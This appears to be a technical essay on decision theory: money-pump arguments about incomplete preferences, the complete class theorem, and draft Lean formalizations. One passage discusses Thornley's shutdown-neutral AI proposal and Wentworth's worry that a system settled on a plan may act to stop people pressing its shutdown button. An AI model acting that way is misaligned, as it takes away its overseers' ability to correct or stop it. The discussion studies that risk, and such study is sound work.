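Thornley claims that this policy protects the agent from every money pump for completeness and never requires it to act against a preference. He assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows the tree and can reason backward. Suppose the agent turns down A and then has to choose between B and C. The policy could conflict with a preference only if the agent preferred B to C and the policy ruled out B as worse than A but allowed C. By transitivity, C would then also be worse than A. But the agent would have foreseen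 that both options were worse than A, so it would not have turned A down.

This proof is correct for trees of that shape. Thornley adds that it is easy to generalize to larger ones. For trees without chance nodes he is right, but the policy needs a more careful statement:

- **Turning down a branch must count as turning down everything in it.** An agent that moves to the choice between A⁻ and B in the dual-souring tree has declined a branch containing A. If only outcomes that it declined directly counted, it could still take A⁻.
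- **The policy must apply to intermediate moves.** Suppose the agent turns down A and can then take B or move on to a choice between A⁻ and A⁻⁻, a souring of A⁻. It doesn't prefer B to A⁻, so it might move on. Both remaining outcomes are then worse than A, and the policy forbids both.

With these changes, the general proof is simpler than the original. At any point, every outcome in the tree is either still available or already turned down, so an agent that follows both the policy and its preferences aims only for outcomes to which it prefers nothing else in the tree. If the tree is finite and the preferences are acyclic, at least one such outcome exists, even if the preferences aren't transitive. The agent moves only into branches that contain one, so it never gets stuck and never passes up an outcome it prefers to the one it gets.

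Chance nodes are a bigger problem. Suppose an agent turns down a sure $40 for an even chance of $100 or nothing, and loses. It must now choose between getting nothing and paying a dollar. Both are worse than the $40, so the policy forbids both, even though the agent may have complete preferences and has made no mistake. Comparing whole plans as they looked before the coin toss fixes this. But if an agent violates the independence axiom, the plan it likes best in advance can require it to choose an option that it likes less when the time comes, as with the agent who may get to choose between a certain million and a gamble. A version with chance nodes must therefore restrict how the agent ranks gambles.

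### Petersen's theorems

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* contains a rule of this kind that compares plans. Its main assumption is strong acyclicity, also called Suzumura consistency, which means that if each prospect in a chain is at least as good as the next, the agent does not strictly prefer the last to the first. An agent can satisfy this and still have a gap between X and Z when it finds X at least as good as Y and Y at least as good as Z. The coffee drinker with the sweet tooth violates strong acyclicity. Preferences are strongly acyclic if and only if some complete and transitive ranking extends them.

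The rule builds on Strong Maximality, which Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Bradley shows that strong acyclicity is necessary and sufficient for the rule to always leave at least one option. If preferences are transitive, rejecting options that are just as good as a rejected one rules out no further options, so the rule permits any option unless the agent prefers an alternative to it.

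Petersen adds the condition that a plan must not have been worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier node, and calls the result Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM). The comparison has to include plans that are no longer available, because comparing A⁻ only with B would not exclude A⁻.

| Proposition | How the agent chooses | Assumptions beyond strong acyclicity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Myopically, by Strong Maximality | No uncertainty | No pump can force a loss |
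| 2 | Naively, by DSM | No uncertainty | A plan is acceptable later if and only if it was acceptable before |
| 3 | Naively, by DSM | Stable preferences; plans valued by their expected value; the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it | The same, under uncertainty |
| 4 | Backward induction with splitting, by Strong Maximality | None | The agent can still end up with a dominated outcome |
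| 5 | Backward induction with splitting, by DSM | No uncertainty | The agent reaches a strongly maximal outcome |
| 6 | Backward induction, by DSM | Stable preferences; plans valued by their expected value | The same consistency as in Proposition 2, under uncertainty |

Proposition 1 holds because a trade is forced only if the agent strictly prefers what it gets, so a series of forced trades from A to A⁻, together with the preference for A over A⁻, would form a preference cycle. Proposition 2 implies that the agent can reach all the strongly maximal outcomes and no others, so it also avoids the non-forcing pumps.

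Propositions 3 and 6 are less general than they look, because Petersen's model of preferences implies the independence axiom. The model represents an agent with incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions, and one plan is at least as good as another only if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected value.

Other ways of extending gaps to gambles can be dangerous. One natural rule is to prefer a gamble if its outcome is better in some state and the other gamble's outcome is better in none. Francis and Gustafsson apply it to three gambles, where the agent has a gap between B and both A and A⁺:

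| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A⁺ | B | A |
| G₂ | A | A⁺ | B |
| G₃ | B | A | A⁺ |

The agent prefers G₁ to G₂ because of state 1, G₂ to G₃ because of state 2, and G₃ to G₁ because of state 3. These preferences form a cycle, so if the agent would still make each trade at a small enough price, the Upfront Money Pump forces it to pay. If the states are equally likely, Petersen's agent is indifferent between the three gambles, since each gives the same chances of A⁺, A and B.

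### Gustafsson's case for separability

Gustafsson has a forcing pump against gaps too, but it needs a principle of precaution. Suppose an agent can take X now or move on to a choice between X⁻ and Y, and doesn't prefer Y to X⁻. The principle is that it should take X. This protects the agent in the single-souring tree, where it keeps A. In the Precaution Money Pump, the same agent starts with A and knows that it will get up to four offers, which end as soon as it accepts one:

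1. Pay a little to keep A (A⁻).
2. Pay a little more to keep A (A⁻⁻).
3. Swap A for B.
4. Swap A for B⁻. An agent that refuses this too keeps A.

Refusing the third offer leads to a choice between B⁻ and A. The agent doesn't prefer A to B⁻, so precaution requires it to accept the third offer and take B. Refusing the second offer therefore leads to B. This means that refusing the first offer leads in effect to a choice between A⁻⁻ and B. The agent doesn't prefer B to A⁻⁻, so precaution requires it to accept the first offer and take A⁻. The agent therefore pays and ends up with A⁻, when it could have kept A by refusing all four offers.

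Gustafsson derives the principle from the idea that giving up A and then taking A⁻ is an irrational sequence. If the agent's preferences and credences are rational, he argues, at least one choice in the sequence must be irrational. That choice must be giving up A, because by separability choosing A⁻ over B can't be irrational once A is no longer available. He also holds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent actually does later, so giving up A is irrational even if the agent will go on to keep B.

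This is hard to believe of an agent that knows it will keep B. Gustafsson replies that the derivation assumes nothing about what the agent expects. He suspects that people who resist the derivation are imagining a tie-breaking rule that the agent would be irrational to abandon, and such a rule conflicts with separability. Thornley's policy does conflict with separability if rationality requires the agent to follow it, because whether the agent may take A⁻ over B then depends on whether it turned down A.

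The position in *Money-Pump Arguments* closest to this policy is the Conservative Approach, the version of resolute choice in which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to deviate. Gustafsson accepts that this approach never requires an agent to choose against its preferences, and that it would block the Precaution Money Pump if rationality required it. He objects that an agent that planned to keep A had only one reason not to aim for B⁻, which was that it could have had B. At the fourth offer B is no longer available, so taking B⁻ does not seem irrational.

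Rabinowicz offers a possible counterexample to the inference from an irrational sequence of choices to an irrational choice within it. Suppose an agent is undecided between two rankings, B above A above A⁻ and A above A⁻ above B. The first ranking supports swapping A for B, and the second supports swapping B for A⁻, but both put A above A⁻, so the sequence looks irrational even though each swap has some support. Gustafsson answers that the irrationality of a sequence never guides the agent away from completing it.

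Thornley's policy does provide such guidance. Gustafsson may be right that rationality doesn't require an agent to follow it, but that isn't enough to support a prediction about AI systems. Following the policy doesn't make the agent worse off by its own preferences, and it prevents losses, so the threat of losses gives neither the agent nor its designer a reason to remove the gaps in its preferences instead. Francis and Gustafsson concede that the money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cycles. Gustafsson lists ten assumptions for completeness and six for acyclicity.

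### Whether agents would close their own gaps

An agent might have another reason to complete its preferences. In an earlier post, *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth had argued that an agent with gaps can be like a committee of utility maximizers that trades only when every member agrees, and that nobody can exploit such a committee. Wentworth and David Lorell withdraw this conclusion in *Why Not Subagents?*, crediting Nate Soares with the counterargument. Their example is two people, John and David, who share a pizza:

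| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John's utility | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David's utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David can occasionally swap their pizza for one with a random topping, and either can veto the swap. John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Since both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, they can do better with a contract in which each gives up that veto with some probability, set so that the chance of ending up with anchovy stays the same.

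For instance, suppose they start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five toppings. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability 7/9, with the draw made before trading begins. The final probabilities are:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the contract | 0.008 | 0.104 | 0.232 | 0.168 | 0.488 |
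| With the contract | 0.008 | 0.056 | 0.280 | 0.168 | 0.488 |

The contract turns a 0.048 chance of mushroom into a 0.048 chance of pepperoni, so each of them gains 0.048 in expected utility.

Wentworth and Lorell call an agent's preferences "strongly incomplete" if the agent prefers one option to another and does not rank a third against either, which is the pattern in the test for gaps. They argue that any such agent gains by committing itself to more complete preferences, and that an agent without this pattern already has a utility function. They conclude that only utility maximizers are stable.

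The claim about utility functions needs a hypothesis that they don't state. They mention only that preferences are acyclic. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, and has no preference between A and C. These preferences are acyclic and don't fit the pattern, because B is ranked against both of the others. But a utility function would have to put A above C, and the agent doesn't prefer A to C. If strict preference is transitive, the claim is true, and Lean can check the main step:

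```lean
theorem no_strong_gap {Z : Type*} (P : Z → Z → Prop)
    (trans : ∀ x y z, P x y → P y z → P x z)
    (test : ∀ x y z, P x y → P x z ∨ P z x ∨ P y z ∨ P z y) :
    ∀ x y z, P x y → P x z ∨ P z y := by
  intro x y z h
  rcases test x y z h with h' | h' | h' | h'
  · exact .inl h'
  · exact .inr (trans z x y h' h)
  · exact .inl (trans x y z h h')
  · exact .inr h'
```

Because nothing is preferred to itself, the conclusion implies that the options fall into levels, with every option on a higher level preferred to every option on a lower one. With finitely many options, numbering the levels gives a utility function.

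The argument that agents gain by completing their preferences is less secure. The gain is strict only if both kinds of swap have a positive chance of occurring. If nobody ever offers to swap mushroom for anchovy, the contract is useless. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that John and David need the same beliefs about future offers, and that the pair consider the future when they sign the contract but ignore it when they trade. An agent that planned ahead could accept and refuse the same offers without a contract. Petersen's propositions imply that an agent using DSM never follows a plan when it prefers another available one, so it has nothing to gain from such a commitment.

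In a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objects that this only moves the completion to the start, because once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as if it had complete preferences. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could have gone either way.

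Wentworth is right that nobody can tell from a single run whether an agent has a preference gap or is indifferent, but the difference shows up over several choices. An agent with gaps between A-type and B-type options may take either A⁺ or B when offered A, A⁺ and B. It may also take A⁺ when offered A⁺, B and B⁺, which it would never do if it were indifferent between A⁺ and B.

The dispute matters because Thornley has proposed using gaps to design AI systems that don't try to control whether people shut them down. Wentworth worries that a system that has settled on a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button may act to keep anyone from pressing it. A gap alone doesn't prevent this kind of steering. In the single-sweetening tree, an agent that avoids dominated outcomes must give up A because A⁺ is available later, even though it has no preference between A and B. Petersen answers that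 the proposal includes other conditions, and that the gaps are there to stop the agent from preferring one shutdown time to another.

Repeated choices may also close gaps gradually, which Petersen calls trammelling. For an agent that knows its decision tree, the case against trammelling is a conceptual argument, not a theorem. For trees without chance nodes that turn out to be larger than the agent realized, there are three results:

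- If no new outcomes appear, the agent's choices remain as open as before (Proposition 7).
- If new outcomes appear and preferences are transitive, choice remains open among options that are unranked against one another and not worse than any other prospect (Proposition 8).
- If comparability is transitive too, the prospects fall into classes, with everything ranked inside a class and nothing ranked across classes. There are then at least as many prospects among which choice stays open as there are classes (Proposition 9).

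Some trammelling can occur. Suppose an agent trades the egg plus a dollar for the album, and somebody then unexpectedly offers the plain egg for the album. The agent has already given up something better than the plain egg, so it has to refuse, as if it preferred the album.

The assumption in Proposition 9 that comparability is transitive is very restrictive. It fails whenever one outcome is worse than two unranked ones. For example, someone who can't rank an apple against an orange can still rank both above poison. The pizza example also violates the assumption, since cheese is worse than every other topping. The bound therefore does not apply to most realistic agents, though Proposition 8 still may.

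### Claims that are ready for a proof assistant

Several of these results need only finite trees and an arbitrary preference relation. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* refers to an updated paper for the precise statements of Petersen's propositions, so a formalization of them should start from that paper.

| Claim | Readiness |
|---|---|
| With transitivity, the small-improvement pattern implies a gap | Ready; a few lines |
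| Thornley's policy never conflicts with preference | Ready for trees without chance nodes, with the two changes above; Le Roux's Rocq proof already shows that a safe plan exists |
| Propositions 1, 2 and 5 | Ready, once plans and DSM have formal definitions |
| Propositions 3 and 6 | Ready if the set of utility functions is part of the definition of the agent; otherwise a representation theorem has to come first |
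| Propositions 7 to 9 | Need a definition of how a tree grows when the agent discovers new options |
| The Precaution Money Pump forces a loss | Ready with precaution as a hypothesis; deriving precaution also requires formal rules for "irrational" |
| Agents gain by completing their preferences | The pizza calculation is ready; the general claim needs a model of the offers and of how the parties bargain |
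| An agent that knows its tree is never trammelled | Not ready, because the two sides disagree about what counts as trammelling |

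## The complete class theorem

The complete-class theorem is about how to act without knowing the state. It takes the agent's preferences as given, as a numerical loss for every action in every state, whereas money-pump arguments are about which preferences an agent may have. Abraham Wald published the main versions of the theorem between 1947 and 1950. In the version for finitely many states, every admissible rule (one that no other rule dominates) minimizes average risk under some prior.

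### The proof for finitely many states

A rule's risk vector lists its risk in each state. In the two-urn example, the rule that guesses urn 1 only after a green ball has the risk vector (3, 1.2). The risk set contains the risk vectors of all rules, including randomized ones, which give each action a probability after each observation. Risk is linear in these probabilities, so taking a weighted average of two rules' probabilities gives a rule whose risk vector is the same weighted average of their risk vectors. The risk set is therefore convex.

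1. Let r be the risk vector of an admissible rule, and let U be the set of vectors that are smaller than r in every entry. No vector in U belongs to the risk set, because the rule behind it would dominate the admissible one.
2. U is convex too, so by the separating hyperplane theorem there is a nonzero vector w with w·u ≤ w·s for every u in U and every s in the risk set.
3. No entry of w is negative. If one were, we could make the same entry of u so negative that w·u exceeded w·s.
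4. Dividing w by the sum of its entries gives a prior π. Letting u approach r gives π·r ≤ π·s for every s in the risk set, so the rule is Bayes for π.

In the urn example, the risk set is a polygon, and the rule with risks (3, 1.2) is at one of its corners. Many lines touch the polygon at this corner without crossing it, and they correspond to the priors from 0.146 to 0.545 on urn 1. An equal mixture of this rule and the one that guesses urn 1 after blue or green has risks (2, 2.4), halfway along an edge. Only one line touches the polygon there without crossing it, so the mixture is Bayes only for the prior 6/11 on urn 1.

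*Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) uses a slightly different proof. It enlarges the risk set by adding every vector that lies above one of its members, shows that the enlarged set is closed, and then takes a hyperplane that touches this set at r. Showing that the set is closed requires compactness assumptions. The proof above doesn't need the enlarged set to be closed, so a formal version can leave those assumptions out.

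The minimax theorem gives another proof when there are finitely many actions and observations. Fix an admissible rule and consider a game in which an opponent picks the state and a statistician picks a rule. The opponent's payoff is the risk of the chosen rule minus the risk of the fixed one. The statistician can't guarantee a negative payoff, because that would take a rule with lower risk than the fixed one in every state, and the fixed rule is admissible. By the minimax theorem, the opponent can randomize over states so that the expected payoff is at least zero whatever the statistician does. This distribution over states is a prior, and the fixed rule has the lowest average risk under it. EconCSLib already has a finite minimax theorem, so this is probably the shortest proof for someone working in that library.

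### Why the rules have to include randomized ones

The theorem is false without randomization, as in Demski's example with three actions. Another counterexample has three rules with risks (1, 4), (4, 1) and (3, 3). Neither of the first two dominates the third, but the third is never Bayes, because under any prior one of the first two has an average risk of at most 2.5. With randomization, an equal mixture of the first two has risks (2.5, 2.5) and dominates the third.

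The theorem therefore gives someone who can't randomize no reason to give up the third rule. In practice this exception is small, because any irrelevant event in the data can replace the coin if its probability is one half in both states.

A randomized rule can pick a pure rule at random before the data arrive, as in Rougier's notes, or pick an action at random afterwards. With finitely many observations, both methods give the same risk set, but the second is easier to formalize. With three colours and two guesses, the second method takes three numbers, the probability of the first guess for each colour, while a distribution over the eight pure rules takes seven.

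Randomization is unnecessary if any average of two actions is also an action and the loss is a convex function of the action. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2021) gives this standard condition. Suppose an agent has to state a credence *a* in rain and loses *a*² if the day is dry and (1 − *a*)² if it rains. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between 0.2 and 0.6, its average loss is 0.20 on a dry day and 0.40 on a rainy one. If it states 0.4, it loses only 0.16 and 0.36.

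### Priors with zeros

The converse of the theorem is false, because a Bayes rule can be inadmissible. For example, if the only two rules have risks (1, 4) and (1, 5) and the prior gives the first state probability 1, both have an average risk of 1. Both are therefore Bayes, but the first dominates the second.

A Bayes rule can't be dominated if the prior gives every state positive probability, since a dominating rule would then have a lower average risk. *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) uses this argument to conclude that every Bayes rule is admissible, but the argument works only if the dominating rule does better in some state with positive prior probability. A Bayes rule is also admissible if every other Bayes rule for the same prior has the same risk vector.

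Some admissible rules are not Bayes for any positive prior. In the credence example, stating 0 is admissible because any other answer has a higher loss on a dry day. But if rain has prior probability q, the best answer is q, so stating 0 is Bayes only when q = 0. Rougier's version of the theorem, in which a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes for some positive prior, is therefore too strong. It is true when there are finitely many pure rules, as in Rougier's polygon, but it can fail when the risk set has a curved boundary.

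The definition of "admissible" matters as well. In *On Experiments* (2025), a rule is admissible if no other rule is strictly better in every state. Under this weaker definition, the rule with risks (1, 5) is admissible, and with finitely many states the theorem becomes a clean equivalence. These are the correct versions for finitely many states and finite risks:

| Property of a rule | Relation to Bayes rules |
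|---|---|
| No rule is strictly better in every state | Equivalent to being Bayes for some prior |
| No rule dominates it | Implies being Bayes for some prior, which may contain zeros |
| Bayes for a positive prior | Implies that no rule dominates it; the converse holds with finitely many pure rules |

The sure-loss and weak-loss versions of the Dutch book theorem differ in the same way, since only the weak-loss version excludes zero probabilities. But the no-arbitrage theorem in *formal-mathfin* doesn't directly give the last row of this table, because a trader can hold a negative amount of an asset, while the probability of using a rule can't be negative.

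### When the Bayes rules form a complete class

A class of rules is complete if, for every rule outside it, some rule inside it dominates that rule. It is essentially complete if, for every rule outside it, some rule inside it does at least as well in every state.

A proof that every admissible rule is Bayes doesn't establish that the Bayes rules form a complete class, because there may be no admissible rules. Suppose the available rules are numbered n = 1, 2, 3, ... and rule n has risk 1 + 1/n in both states. Each rule dominates the one before it, so none is admissible, and none is Bayes because the next one always has a lower average risk. "Every admissible rule is Bayes" is then vacuously true, but the class of Bayes rules is empty and therefore not complete.

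The Bayes rules form a complete class if the risk set is also closed and risks are bounded below. Suppose a rule with risk vector r is not Bayes. By the theorem it is not admissible, so some rule dominates it. Among the vectors in the risk set that are no larger than r in any state, let s be one whose entries have the smallest sum. Such a vector exists because the risk set is closed and risks are bounded below. A rule with risk vector s dominates the original rule. No rule dominates this new one, because the dominating rule's risk vector would also be no larger than r in any state and would have a smaller sum than s. The new rule is therefore admissible, and so it is Bayes. With finitely many actions and observations, the risk set is always closed and bounded.

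Under these conditions, the admissible rules are the smallest complete class, since a complete class can't leave out a rule that nothing dominates. Polson and Zantedeschi say that the claim that admissible rules are Bayes rules or limits of Bayes rules is equivalent to the claim that the Bayes rules are essentially complete. Their compactness assumptions exclude the example with 1 + 1/n, but in general the two claims are separate, and each needs its own formal proof.

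### Infinite losses

Forecasters often use logarithmic loss, which is infinite when something happens that the forecaster gave probability zero. In an example from Polson and Zantedeschi, someone forecasts the next toss of a coin by quoting the fraction of heads so far. The forecast is 0 or 1 if every toss has landed the same way, which can happen after any number of tosses, so the risk is infinite for every coin that can land either way. Adding half a head and half a tail to the count gives a forecast of 0.75 after one head, and this rule dominates the first because its risk is always finite.

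The dominated forecaster passes one test of coherence, because the expected next forecast would equal the current one if the coin followed the forecasts. This kind of consistency over time, which resembles van Fraassen's Reflection, is therefore not enough for admissibility.

Polson and Zantedeschi prove the hyperplane theorem only for finite risks, and with infinitely many actions the restriction is necessary. To see this, add 1 to every dry-day loss in the credence example, and add an option that costs nothing on a dry day but has an infinite loss if it rains. Stating credence 0 now has a risk of 1 in both states. It is still admissible, because a higher credence costs more on a dry day, and any chance of taking the new option makes the risk in rain infinite. But if rain has positive prior probability, a higher credence is better on average, and if rain has probability zero, the new option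 is better. The rule is therefore admissible but not Bayes for any prior. (This uses the usual convention that zero times infinity is zero, which Mathlib also follows.)

### Infinitely many states

Suppose the state is a real number θ and a statistician sees one measurement x, whose error is normally distributed with variance 1. The loss is squared error. Reporting x has a risk of 1 in every state and is admissible, but it is not Bayes. Under a normal prior with mean 0 and variance k², the Bayes rule estimates θ as k²x/(k² + 1), and its average risk is k²/(k² + 1). For k = 10, the average risk of reporting x is higher by 1/101. This difference shrinks as k grows but never reaches zero.

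Reporting x is therefore a limit of Bayes rules. Under some regularity conditions, every admissible rule is such a limit, but not every limit is admissible. When the statistician measures three or more numbers at once and the loss is the total squared error, reporting the measurements is still a limit of Bayes rules, but Charles Stein showed that another rule dominates it.

Duanmu and Roy get an exact equivalence by changing both the admissibility condition and the Bayes condition. They call a rule extended admissible if no other rule is better by at least some fixed positive amount in every state. Their priors may take nonstandard values, which come from a number system that extends the reals with infinitely large and infinitely small numbers. They prove that a rule with finite risks is extended admissible if and only if, under some nonstandard prior, its average risk is within an infinitesimal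 of the minimum. In the normal example, taking k to be infinite makes the excess 1/(k² + 1) infinitesimal.

The proof puts all the states into a hyperfinite set, an infinite set with the same first-order properties as a finite one, and then applies the separating hyperplane theorem much as before. It needs no conditions on the loss or the model. But extended admissibility is weak enough that Stein's inadmissible rule has it, and Duanmu and Roy leave a similar characterization of ordinary admissibility as an open problem.

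Extended admissibility resembles the definition of a sure loss that the Dutch book theorem needs when there are infinitely many states, which is a loss of at least some fixed amount in every state. The priors are also similar to the probabilities in the Dutch book theorem. Heath and Sudderth proved, and Duanmu and Roy reproved, that when risks are bounded, a rule is extended admissible if and only if it is Bayes for a finitely additive prior.

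Ordinary priors are enough if the set of states is compact and every rule's risk varies continuously with the state. Duanmu and Roy show that neither condition can be dropped. In their example for continuity, the state t is a number from 0 to 1, and a coin lands heads with probability t, except that in state 0 it always lands heads. A statistician sees one toss and estimates the probability of heads, with squared error as the loss.

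Always answering 0 is admissible. Its risk in state t is t², which approaches 0 as t does. A rule that answers a after tails and b after heads has risk close to a² for small t, so it can dominate only if a = 0. Its risk is then at most t² only if b ≤ 2t, which must hold for every positive t, so b = 0 too. But always answering 0 is not Bayes, because the probability of heads is positive in every state, so the best estimate under any ordinary prior is positive. A nonstandard prior concentrated on an infinitesimal t fixes this.

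Other results restrict the observations instead of the states. *A Complete Class Theorem for Statistical Problems with Finite Sample Spaces* (Brown, 1981) covers problems such as estimating a coin's bias from a fixed number of tosses.

### What Mathlib has

Mathlib has most of the definitions needed for the complete class theorem, but not the theorem itself. The table is based on unofficial copies of Mathlib's documentation from April and June 2026.

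| Needed | In Mathlib |
|---|---|
| Randomized rule | `Kernel` with `IsMarkovKernel` |
| Risk in one state | An integral with no name of its own |
| Average risk under a prior | `avgRisk` |
| Lowest average risk | `bayesRisk` |
| Lowest worst-case risk | `minimaxRisk` |
| Bayes rule | `IsBayesEstimator` |
| Dominance, admissibility, complete classes | Missing |
| Minimax theorem for risks | Missing, on the to-do list |

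The library also has `IsArgminEstimator`, which describes a rule that updates the prior on each observation and then minimizes expected loss. Mathlib includes a proof that such a rule is Bayes. For example, with a prior of 0.3 on urn 1, a green ball raises the probability of urn 1 to 0.6. The expected loss is then 2.4 for guessing urn 1 and 6 for guessing urn 2, so the rule guesses urn 1. The June copy doesn't include the converse, that a Bayes rule minimizes expected loss under the updated prior for every observation with positive probability. The converse is also needed to conclude that an agent with an admissible rule acts as if it conditionalized.

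The definitions in Mathlib's *Risk of an estimator* are very general, which creates three traps:

- **The prior can be any measure.** Under the zero measure, every rule has an average risk of zero, so every rule is a Bayes estimator. A theorem that promised only "some measure π" would be trivial.
- **An estimator can be any kernel.** The zero kernel never takes an action and has zero risk in every state. If the definition of admissibility let it compete, it would dominate every rule with a positive risk anywhere.
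- **Losses can be infinite.** They are extended nonnegative reals, so the theorem needs an explicit bound to exclude cases like the infinitely bad option above.

Textbooks don't always put such conditions in the statement of a theorem. *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (2026) gives an example from a related result, the local asymptotic minimax bound, which limits how well any estimator can do near a given state. The textbook states the bound for all bowl-shaped losses, but its proof first adds a continuity condition on the loss and a condition that keeps the scaled errors from escaping to infinity. The Lean version lists both as hypotheses.

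A complete-class theorem could also be in a separate project. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) describes an archive of 211 formalized projects maintained by AI agents. The first 150 titles in its alphabetical list include linear programming duality, finitely generated cones and the existence of Nash equilibria, but no complete-class theorem.

### Draft definitions and target statements

For finitely many states, observations and actions, it is simplest to avoid measure theory:

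```lean
variable {Θ X A : Type*} [Fintype Θ] [Fintype X] [Fintype A]

def IsRule (δ : X → A → ℝ) : Prop := ∀ x, δ x ∈ stdSimplex ℝ A

def risk (L : Θ → A → ℝ) (P : Θ → X → ℝ) (δ : X → A → ℝ) (θ : Θ) : ℝ :=
  ∑ x, P θ x * ∑ a, δ x a * L θ a

def Admissible (L : Θ → A → ℝ) (P : Θ → X → ℝ) (δ : X → A → ℝ) : Prop :=
  IsRule δ ∧ ∀ δ', IsRule δ' → ¬ risk L P δ' < risk L P δ

def IsBayes (L : Θ → A → ℝ) (P : Θ → X → ℝ) (π : Θ → ℝ)
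    (δ : X → A → ℝ) : Prop :=
  IsRule δ ∧ ∀ δ', IsRule δ' →
    ∑ θ, π θ * risk L P δ θ ≤ ∑ θ, π θ * risk L P δ' θ

theorem admissible_is_bayes [Nonempty Θ] (L : Θ → A → ℝ)
    (P : Θ → X → ℝ) (δ : X → A → ℝ) (h : Admissible L P δ) :
    ∃ π ∈ stdSimplex ℝ Θ, IsBayes L P π δ := by
  sorry

theorem admissible_complete (L : Θ → A → ℝ) (P : Θ → X → ℝ)
    (δ : X → A → ℝ) (hδ : IsRule δ) (h : ¬ Admissible L P δ) :
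    ∃ δ', Admissible L P δ' ∧ risk L P δ' < risk L P δ := by
  sorry
```

`L θ a` is the loss from action a in state θ, `P θ x` is the probability of observation x in that state, and `δ x a` is the probability that the rule takes action a after observing x. `stdSimplex` is Mathlib's name for the set of probability vectors. The symbol `<` between two risk functions means that the first is no larger in any state and smaller in at least one, which is the definition of dominance. A reader could easily mistake it for "smaller in every state".

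The first theorem formalizes the hyperplane argument, using Mathlib's `geometric_hahn_banach_open` for the separation. The second formalizes the argument about the smallest sum. Together they show that the Bayes rules form a complete class. Neither proof uses the assumption that the entries of `P` are probabilities, so the statements omit that assumption.

The result for positive priors is short enough to prove here:

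```lean
theorem positive_bayes_admissible (L : Θ → A → ℝ) (P : Θ → X → ℝ)
    (π : Θ → ℝ) (hπ : ∀ θ, 0 < π θ) (δ : X → A → ℝ)
    (h : IsBayes L P π δ) : Admissible L P δ := by
  refine ⟨h.1, fun δ' hδ' hlt => ?_⟩
  obtain ⟨hle, θ₀, hθ₀⟩ := Pi.lt_def.mp hlt
  exact absurd (h.2 δ' hδ') (not_le.mpr (Finset.sum_lt_sum
    (fun θ _ => mul_le_mul_of_nonneg_left (hle θ) (hπ θ).le)
    ⟨θ₀, Finset.mem_univ θ₀, mul_lt_mul_of_pos_left hθ₀ (hπ θ₀)⟩))
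```

A contribution to Mathlib should use the library's own definitions. The states still have to be finite, but the observations and actions don't:

```lean
open MeasureTheory ProbabilityTheory

theorem admissible_isBayesEstimator {Θ X Y : Type*} [Finite Θ] [Nonempty Θ]
    [MeasurableSpace Θ] [MeasurableSingletonClass Θ]
    [MeasurableSpace X] [MeasurableSpace Y]
    (ℓ : Θ → Y → ENNReal) (hℓ : Measurable (Function.uncurry ℓ))
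    (C : NNReal) (hC : ∀ θ y, ℓ θ y ≤ C)
    (P : Kernel Θ X) [IsMarkovKernel P]
    (κ : Kernel X Y) [IsMarkovKernel κ]
    (adm : ∀ κ' : Kernel X Y, IsMarkovKernel κ' →
      ¬ ((fun θ => ∫⁻ y, ℓ θ y ∂((κ' ∘ₖ P) θ)) <
         (fun θ => ∫⁻ y, ℓ θ y ∂((κ ∘ₖ P) θ)))) :
    ∃ π : Measure Θ, IsProbabilityMeasure π ∧ IsBayesEstimator ℓ P κ π := by
  sorry
```

`IsProbabilityMeasure π` excludes the zero prior, `IsMarkovKernel κ'` excludes the zero kernel, and `hC` excludes infinite losses.

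### What the loss function already assumes

Each of these theorems takes the loss function as an input, and so assumes that the agent's preferences within each state are complete, transitive and numerical. This excludes agents with cyclic preferences, such as the professor with the three contracts, and agents with incomplete preferences, such as the one with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album.

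Risk is also an expected value, so the agent already maximizes expected utility whenever it knows the probabilities, as with a coin toss or a draw from a known urn. The theorem adds only weights for the different states.

These weights need not be the agent's credences. Dominance compares risks only within a state, so doubling every loss in urn 1 leaves the same rules admissible. But it shifts the range of priors for which guessing urn 1 only after green is best, from 0.146–0.545 to 0.079–0.375. The agent's choice of rule constrains each state's probability multiplied by the scale of its losses, but not either factor alone. To read the weights as credences, we must assume that losses in different states are on a common scale.

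The theorem can be extended to some preferential gaps. If an agent has several loss functions and no way to weigh them against each other, we can treat each pair of a state and a loss function as a separate state. If no other rule does at least as well as the agent's on every pair and better on at least one, the agent's rule minimizes a weighted sum of risks over the pairs. The agent then acts, in this one problem, as if it had complete preferences. But the weights come from the rule it chose, and it could have chosen another admissible rule with different weights.

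## From the separate results to expected utility maximization

The AI risk argument needs a stronger claim than any single result above, namely that an agent that avoids dominated strategies can be represented as maximizing expected utility. An agent can be represented this way if its ranking of prospects matches their ranking by the expected value of some utility function, even if the agent calculates nothing.

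### Where the claim comes from

Steve Omohundro made the claim in a 2007 paper on self-improving AI, which presents a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". The original theorem assumes that preferences satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. In Omohundro's best-known example, someone with cyclic preferences, who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. Thornley objects that this argument excludes cycles but not preferential gaps, and that Omohundro ignores continuity.

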